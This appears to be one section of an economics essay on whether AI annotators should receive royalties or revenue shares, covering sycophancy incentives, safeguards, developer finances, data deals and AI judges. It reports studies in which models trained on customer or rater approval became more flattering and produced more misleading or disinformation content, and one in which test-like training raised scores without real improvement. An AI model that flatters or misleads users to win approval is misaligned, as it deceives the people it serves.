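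Annotators without a stake don't always favour flattery, though. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared how agreeable people's chosen and rejected answers were. In data from Anthropic's crowdworkers, the chosen answer was more agreeable 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points among visitors to Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. Much of the preference for agreeable answers was also reasonable, because the user was right. When users made invalid moral claims, Arena's visitors favoured agreeable answers by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable ones.

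The preference for flattery depends on who gives the feedback and what the developer asks them to do. Shapira and colleagues suspect that people who rate answers to their own questions produce more flattering models than independent raters, because they may believe the mistake in their question. A royalty could make independent raters more like these users, since both would have a reason to favour the pleasing answer.

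### Whether a small royalty is enough to matter

One person's share of a large pool is too small to reward careful work, but it could still encourage flattering answers, because picking one takes no extra effort. An annotator who is undecided between two answers might choose the flattering one for even a cent, though many people would ignore so small a sum or refuse to slant their answers for it. A message on a workers' forum about which answers sell could also influence hundreds of annotators at once.

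El and Zou (2025) provide the closest evidence on training for revenue in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained two small models on messages preferred by simulated customers, voters and social media users. After one kind of training, a Llama model's product descriptions beat those of the untrained version in about 56% of comparisons, and the proportion that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. A Qwen model's social media posts won 57.5% of comparisons, and the proportion containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%.

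El and Zou measured 20 combinations of model, training method and type of harm, and harmful content increased in 18 of them. The two exceptions were both disinformation in the Llama model's social media posts. Real people who compared the Llama model's product descriptions also preferred the trained version, about 56% of the time. Nobody in the experiment held a stake, and the simulated customers chose what appealed to them. But a royalty would encourage annotators to reward messages that appeal to customers, including ones the annotators knew to be misleading.

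A revenue share is riskiest where customers can't check a model's answers and so rely most on the annotator's judgement. A programmer soon finds out whether a model's code runs, so an annotator with a royalty on a coding model has a good reason to reward code that works. But a patient may never discover that a reassuring medical answer was wrong, so a royalty on a medical model gives the annotator less reason to reward accuracy.

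### Safeguards

Some measures protect against slanting answers towards revenue, others against exaggeration.

| Safeguard | Slanting towards revenue | Exaggeration | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shares | Each person gains less by slanting | Influence earns nothing extra | Little reward for care |
| Delayed payment | Helps if customers eventually object | No effect | Annotators wait and bear more risk |
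| Pay unlinked to revenue | Removes the motive | No effect on people who care about the model | No share in the model's success |
| Median rule | Fails if most people slant the same way | Works well under some conditions | Ignores strong minority views |

Flat shares, such as those based on hours worked, don't pay people for how much they change the model. But every annotator still earns more when revenue rises, so they all have a reason to favor answers that will sell. Taking the median score doesn't correct a bias that all the raters share. If three raters would honestly score an answer 4, 4 and 7, and each adds a point because it will sell, the median rises from 4 to 5.

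Delayed payment helps when flattery pleases people at first and drives them away later. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation of the GPT-4o update, which was that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A bonus based on the first week's ratings would have rewarded that update, whereas one based on revenue a year later might not have. But a companion chatbot that keeps lonely people talking could be profitable for years, so delaying payment might not discourage it. Annotators who need the money also can't easily wait.

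The simplest way to keep a stake from influencing people's ratings is to pay them an amount that doesn't depend on revenue. A fixed yearly payment would do this and still be a lasting claim. A developer could also give nurses who rate medical answers a share of the revenue from its coding product. They would benefit from the company's success without earning more from answers that reassure patients, but the share would give them no extra reason to rate those answers carefully.

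Hao and Duan suggest a safeguard against exaggeration that needs no payments. The developer gives each rater a weight, and reduces it more the further her predictions are from what customers prefer. A rater who thinks there is a 70% chance that customers will prefer A has an average squared error of 0.21 if she says 70%, but 0.30 if she says 100%, so exaggerating would reduce her influence. But the scheme rewards raters for predicting what customers like. For the question about six hours of chatting, it would give the most weight to raters who correctly predicted that customers would prefer the invitation to keep talking.

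Where pleasing customers may conflict with serving them well, a developer could separate financial stakes from voting power. It could pay annotators a fixed amount to make simple choices between answers, and have a representative panel with no share in the revenue decide how the chatbot should respond to heavy users.

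## How much claims would pay and whether they would last

Anthropic's accounts, which it published while preparing to sell shares to the public, give a rough idea of what a royalty might pay people who accept a lower wage in return. The company took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). A 1% royalty on that revenue would have been $170 million. Split equally, it would have paid $1,700 each to 100,000 contributors, or $170 each to a million.

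### One per cent of Anthropic's revenue

Those headcounts are illustrative. Chalkidis found no information about who the annotators of recent models were, and the few published numbers vary widely. OpenAI used about 40 contractors in 2022, and 134,565 workers have joined Karya. Neither group trained Claude, but $170 million split equally would come to $4.25 million each for 40 people, or about $1,260 each for 134,565. If 50 million users who had clicked a thumbs up also qualified, each person would get about $3.40.

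The median US data worker in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey earned $5,655 a quarter. A $1,700 payment would add 30% to that, enough to matter to someone on public assistance, while a $170 payment would add 3%.

A share of profit would have paid much less, and the amount would have depended on which measure of profit the contract used. Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of running the business. Anthropic also reports an adjusted figure that excludes the cost of paying staff in shares and some charitable charges. The table shows what a 1% share would have paid each of 100,000 contributors. The adjusted profit is estimated from the company's published margins.

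| 1% share of | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Revenue | $1,160 | $1,700 |
| Adjusted operating profit | About $220 | About $255 |
| Operating profit | $97 | Nothing |

Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. It mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts, but its costs also included $2 billion in charges for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity. Without those charges it would have made about $1.4 billion, and a 1% share of that profit would have paid 100,000 contributors about $143 each. OpenAI had an operating loss of $12.3 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion in the second quarter, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. A 1% royalty on that revenue would have paid the same number of people $670 each, while a share of operating profit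 would have paid nothing.

People whose claims never expire also share the pool with everyone who contributes later. If 100,000 new people qualify each year, 500,000 will share it after five years, and each payment will fall to a fifth of its original size unless revenue grows. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, which would have far outweighed this dilution. But its quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Once revenue levelled off, each new group of contributors would reduce the payments to earlier ones.

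### What data deals have paid

Existing deals for training data rarely include a royalty for the people who produced it. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) examined 73 public deals and found only six that mentioned sharing revenue with these people. Only one of the six disclosed an amount, $2,500. Fifteen of the other deals disclosed amounts totaling $677.3 million. Jia and colleagues conclude that documented royalties round to zero.

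This is weaker evidence than it looks, because 57 of the 73 deals have no disclosed amount, including five of the six that shared revenue. The $2,500 also equals an author's half of the $5,000 per book in a HarperCollins deal that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe. If it comes from that deal, it is the payment for one book, and comparing it with the total for 15 deals is misleading. Reddit is a clearer example. In early 2024 it had data licences worth a total of $203 million over two to three years, and the volunteers who wrote the posts got no share.

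In Oderinwale and Kazlauskas's own count, 7 of 24 major deals paid the original creators. That figure looks more generous partly because it includes any payment, not just a share of revenue. Their examples of direct payment include €0.30 to €2 for a music track and Mercor's hourly fees for experts, so not all seven deals are examples of lasting claims.

Most of these deals cover news, images, academic work or online posts, and the seller is usually a publisher or platform that already holds the material. Developers commission feedback instead, so annotators at least get paid directly. But a developer that commissions feedback for its own use doesn't later sell the data, so it has no sale proceeds to share with them.

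Feedback is also much cheaper than text. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would cost to pay people to write the training text of 64 language models from scratch. The paper keeps the estimate low by assuming that people type 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At that rate, a trillion words cost about $2.1 billion. The text would have cost more than 10% of a year's revenue for eight of the ten developers compared, and more than a full year's revenue for three of them.

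By contrast, a million comparisons that take five minutes each would cost $1.25 million at $15 an hour. A company with Anthropic's revenue could easily double that pay. Kandpal and Raffel suggest royalties for authors partly because only the richest developers could afford to pay for text upfront. That reason mostly doesn't apply to feedback, since smaller developers can already afford some. It might apply to a start-up that needs a lot of work from expensive specialists.

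### A developer that pays alone

Suppose two developers sell the same service for $100, and it costs each of them $85 to provide. One promises contributors 10% of its revenue, so it keeps $5 per sale while its rival keeps $15. If the rival cuts its price to $90, it still earns $5. The developer that pays contributors would have only $81 left after the royalty if it matched that price, and would lose $4 on every sale. With a royalty rate of *r*, the lowest price that covers its costs is

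$$\text{lowest price} = \frac{\text{cost}}{1-r}$$

which is $94.44 for a 10% royalty and $85.86 for a 1% royalty. A rival without a royalty can charge $85.

Developers face strong pressure to lower prices. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, more than three times what a 1% royalty would have cost. Semafor's *OpenAI sales growth slows, unnerving investors ahead of planned IPO* (2026) described both OpenAI and Anthropic as increasingly caught in a price war with Chinese competitors. Competition is therefore a serious objection to a 10% royalty but a much weaker one to a 1% royalty, especially if the royalty helps the developer attract better experts.

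A share of profit avoids part of this problem. The price that earns a company the most profit is the same whether its owners keep all of the profit or 99% of it, whereas a royalty on revenue adds to the cost of each sale. But a profit share leaves less for investors, and Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. A developer that offers investors less than its rivals may find it harder to raise that much money.

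RadicalxChange also cites competition to explain why no company has adopted the plan in the Anthropic memo. If every developer owed the same 10%, all would have to charge at least $94.44, and none could undercut the others by refusing to pay. A government could require the 10% payment on every sale in its country, wherever the developer trained its model. Customers would then bear much of the cost, and developers that sold mostly in other countries would still have an advantage in those countries.

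### Payments that cost creators their customers

Even if every company had to pay, the payments could change how companies treat the people who receive them. Luo and colleagues showed this with a model of a platform that sells two creators' work alongside work generated by an AI trained on it. The table applies their formulas to one of the paper's examples, assuming 1,000 customers and counting one unit of the model's money as $100.

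| | Before AI | AI, no payment for data | AI, with payment for data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Customers of the lower-quality creator | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| Customers of the higher-quality creator | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| Customers who use the platform's AI | None | 602 | 925 |
| Customers who go elsewhere | 450 | 0 | 0 |
| Price of creators' work | $27.50 | $35.10 | $62.50 |
| Price of AI-generated work | None | $55 | $55 |
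| Lower-quality creator's income | $1,031 | $516 | $7,631 |

Creators receive 30% of the revenue from their own sales, and the lower-quality creator needs $516 to cover her costs. If the platform doesn't pay for data, it can charge at most $35.10 for creators' work without losing her and her data. If it does pay, the two creators split 30% of the AI revenue equally, so she earns $7,631 without selling anything, and the platform can charge $62.50.

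In this example, paying for data reduces the platform's profit by about 9%, so the platform would pay only if the law required it. But when creators' costs are high enough, the platform prefers to pay, because keeping creators through sales would mean charging too little for their work. In both cases, total benefit to everyone in the model rises despite the loss to consumers, because more customers get work that suits them exactly.

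These results rest on strong assumptions: that the platform's AI earns nothing without the creators' material, that creators who leave can take their data, and that customers can get exactly what they want from the AI without effort. Luo and colleagues also considered an AI that takes effort to use, and found that the lower-quality creator regains some customers if the effort is high enough. If the platform pays creators according to how much their data contributes to the AI instead of equally, a creator whose data adds little may not earn enough to stay.

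Most annotators don't sell their services through the developer, but some doctors might. A company could employ them for online consultations and also ask them to rate its medical chatbot. If it paid only for consultations, it would have to give them enough patients to keep them as raters, but if it also paid well for ratings, it could send most patients to the chatbot. The doctors might then earn more but lose the work they trained for. They could threaten to stop rating, but they couldn't take back ratings the company already owned, so their bargaining power would last only as long as the company needed new ones.

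### Selling through an intermediary

Contributors might do better if an intermediary negotiated for all of them. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) analyses such an intermediary. Its model is mainly about creative content, but the paper mentions detailed rubric scores in RLHF as one way a developer can verify quality, so parts of the model could apply to expert feedback.

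In the model, each person's work is an imperfect estimate of the best answer *X*:

$$s_i = X + \varepsilon_i + \beta_i\,\eta$$

Here *ε<sub>i</sub>* is the person's own error, which shrinks if she puts in more effort. The shared error *η* affects many people at once, and *β<sub>i</sub>* measures how strongly it affects her. Among annotators, the shared error could be a habit of overrating long answers. Hiring another thousand people with the same habit would not remove it.

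Suppose an expert does not share the common error, each unit of her effort is worth $1 to the developer, and *h* units cost her *h*²/200 dollars. Together they gain the most from 100 units, because each further unit costs more than it is worth. But she would supply 100 units only if the developer paid $1 for each, which would leave it with no gain. If the developer sets the price, it does best by offering 50 cents per unit and getting 50 units.

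She therefore supplies half of the ideal amount. In a very large market where everyone shares the common error equally, people supply about 79% of it. Dai and colleagues call this difference the "originality penalty". The penalty does not mean developers pay original people less per unit. Most people's work overlaps, so the ideal amount of it is already small, and a developer that cut it further would lose valuable information.

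The intermediary solves the problem by setting a price per unit and a separate fixed amount. In this example, it pays the expert $1 per unit but deducts a fixed $25, and charges the developer on the same terms. The figures assume the intermediary has no running costs and the two sides have equal bargaining power.

| | Developer sets the price | Intermediary negotiates |
|---|---:|---:|
| Units of effort | 50 | 100 |
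| Value to the developer | $50 | $100 |
| Payment to the expert | $25 | $75 |
| Cost of the effort to the expert | $12.50 | $50 |
| Expert's net gain | $12.50 | $25 |
| Developer's net gain | $25 | $25 |

The expert makes the full effort because she still earns $1 for each unit, and the fixed deduction only affects how the two sides divide the gain. In other cases the fixed amount could be a subsidy, for example to keep an expert who could take a better job.

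Dai and colleagues present this as a benchmark, not a finished policy, because their intermediary knows everyone's costs and originality and can verify effort. A buyer of ordinary comparisons struggles to verify effort. The intermediary would also find it hard to set a price. Reader demand gives some idea of an article's value, but few people want to buy a comparison between two chatbot answers except to train or test a model. Dai and colleagues add that joint negotiation would probably need an exemption from antitrust law.

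Their solution supports a cooperative that negotiates better prices. It does not support a royalty, because it does not require payments to continue after the work is done.

### Replacing human judgements

Contributors have less bargaining power if developers can do without them. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains how a developer can make some comparisons automatically. For example, the developer asks a model for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g, then asks again without that condition. The first poem becomes the chosen answer and the second the rejected one, without anyone having to read either. Another model can judge answers that have no such simple test. Many teams new to RLHF skip human comparisons altogether and rely on AI feedback or existing reward models.

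Written principles can also replace some case-by-case training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) reports experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas almost eliminated its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas. Documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also helped. Training on cases that closely resembled the test raised the test score but did not improve results on separate audits. If this holds for newer models, a good explanation of a principle may be worth more than many examples of it, and the people who write the explanations will matter more than those who judge individual cases.

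None of this shows how much human feedback the leading developers still buy. Lambert says the balance between human and AI comparisons in the latest models is unknown. He adds that much of the other human work is now writing prompts and doing tasks at the limit of what models can do. Demand for specialists is therefore likely to outlast demand for routine annotators.

Dai and colleagues give a theoretical reason to keep some independent people. In a second version of their model, less original creators rely on AI more as it improves, which makes their errors more alike. If the original creators leave, even unlimited work from the less original ones can't raise the AI's accuracy above a fixed ceiling. With *β* and the variance of *η* both set at 1, the ceiling is 1 if nobody relies on AI and 0.5 if the extra variance from relying on AI is twice the AI's accuracy. Dai and colleagues assume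 that better AI makes errors more alike and don't measure it, but annotators who ask a chatbot which answer is better could cause a similar problem.

The form of a royalty can speed up the replacement of human judges with AI. Suppose a human comparison costs $1.25 and carries a royalty that the developer expects to cost another $5. Using an AI judge instead saves the developer $6.25, before the cost of the AI, so the developer has a reason to switch even if the AI is somewhat less accurate. If contributors share a fixed 1% of revenue, replacing one comparison saves the developer only the $1.25.

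A contract also has to specify how to count AI judgements that depend on human ones. If a developer trains an AI judge on 10,000 human comparisons and uses it to label 990,000 more pairs, people have supplied only 1% of the labels directly, but their judgement has influenced all of them. A $170 million pool would pay contributors $1.7 million if it counted only the labels they supplied, and $170 million if it counted every label that depended on their work. A fixed percentage agreed in advance would avoid this dispute, provided it did not shrink as the number of human labels fell.

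### Claims on later models

A royalty on one model may not last long. Suppose a developer trains a second model largely on the first model's answers, then withdraws the first. The second model may have learned the caution about medicines that annotators taught the first. If the annotators' contract covers only the first model, their payments stop even though the developer still benefits from their judgements. A developer could also retrain a model to end its obligations.

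But a claim on every later model would be too broad. Over time, new data, computing and research would account for more of what the models could do, while the list of people to pay kept growing. Old comparisons also become less useful for direct training, and their indirect influence through a model's answers is hard to trace. Jia and colleagues warn that the history of data grows more complex when models train on a mix of human and AI-generated material. They cite an analysis of more than 1,800 datasets, over 70% of which left out licence information. A vendor's records of who did which tasks should be better, but they don't show what passed from one model to the next.

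One compromise is a share that halves with each generation. Contributors to a model would receive 1% of its revenue, 0.5% of its successor's, 0.25% of the next one's, and so on. The developer would never owe more than 2% of any model's revenue, however many generations came before it. If shares did not fade, the developer would owe 5% of the fifth model's revenue.

An even simpler contract would pay a share of the developer's total revenue for a fixed term, such as five years, whichever models it sold. Nobody would have to decide whether a new model was a successor, and retraining would not end the payments. But some people would be paid for feedback the developer had stopped using. For expert rubrics, which a developer can apply directly to new models, a fee for each reuse would match payment to use more closely and still be fairly easy to check.

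Annotators would find it much harder to claim money from another company that trained its model on the first model's answers. That company has no contract with them and may not know who they are. Letting them sue it would create the kind of "litigation lottery" that worried the majority in John Moore's case. They could instead ask their own developer for a share of any fee it receives for licensing a model's answers for training. On a $50 million licence, a 1% share would be worth $500,000, or $5 each for 100,000 people.
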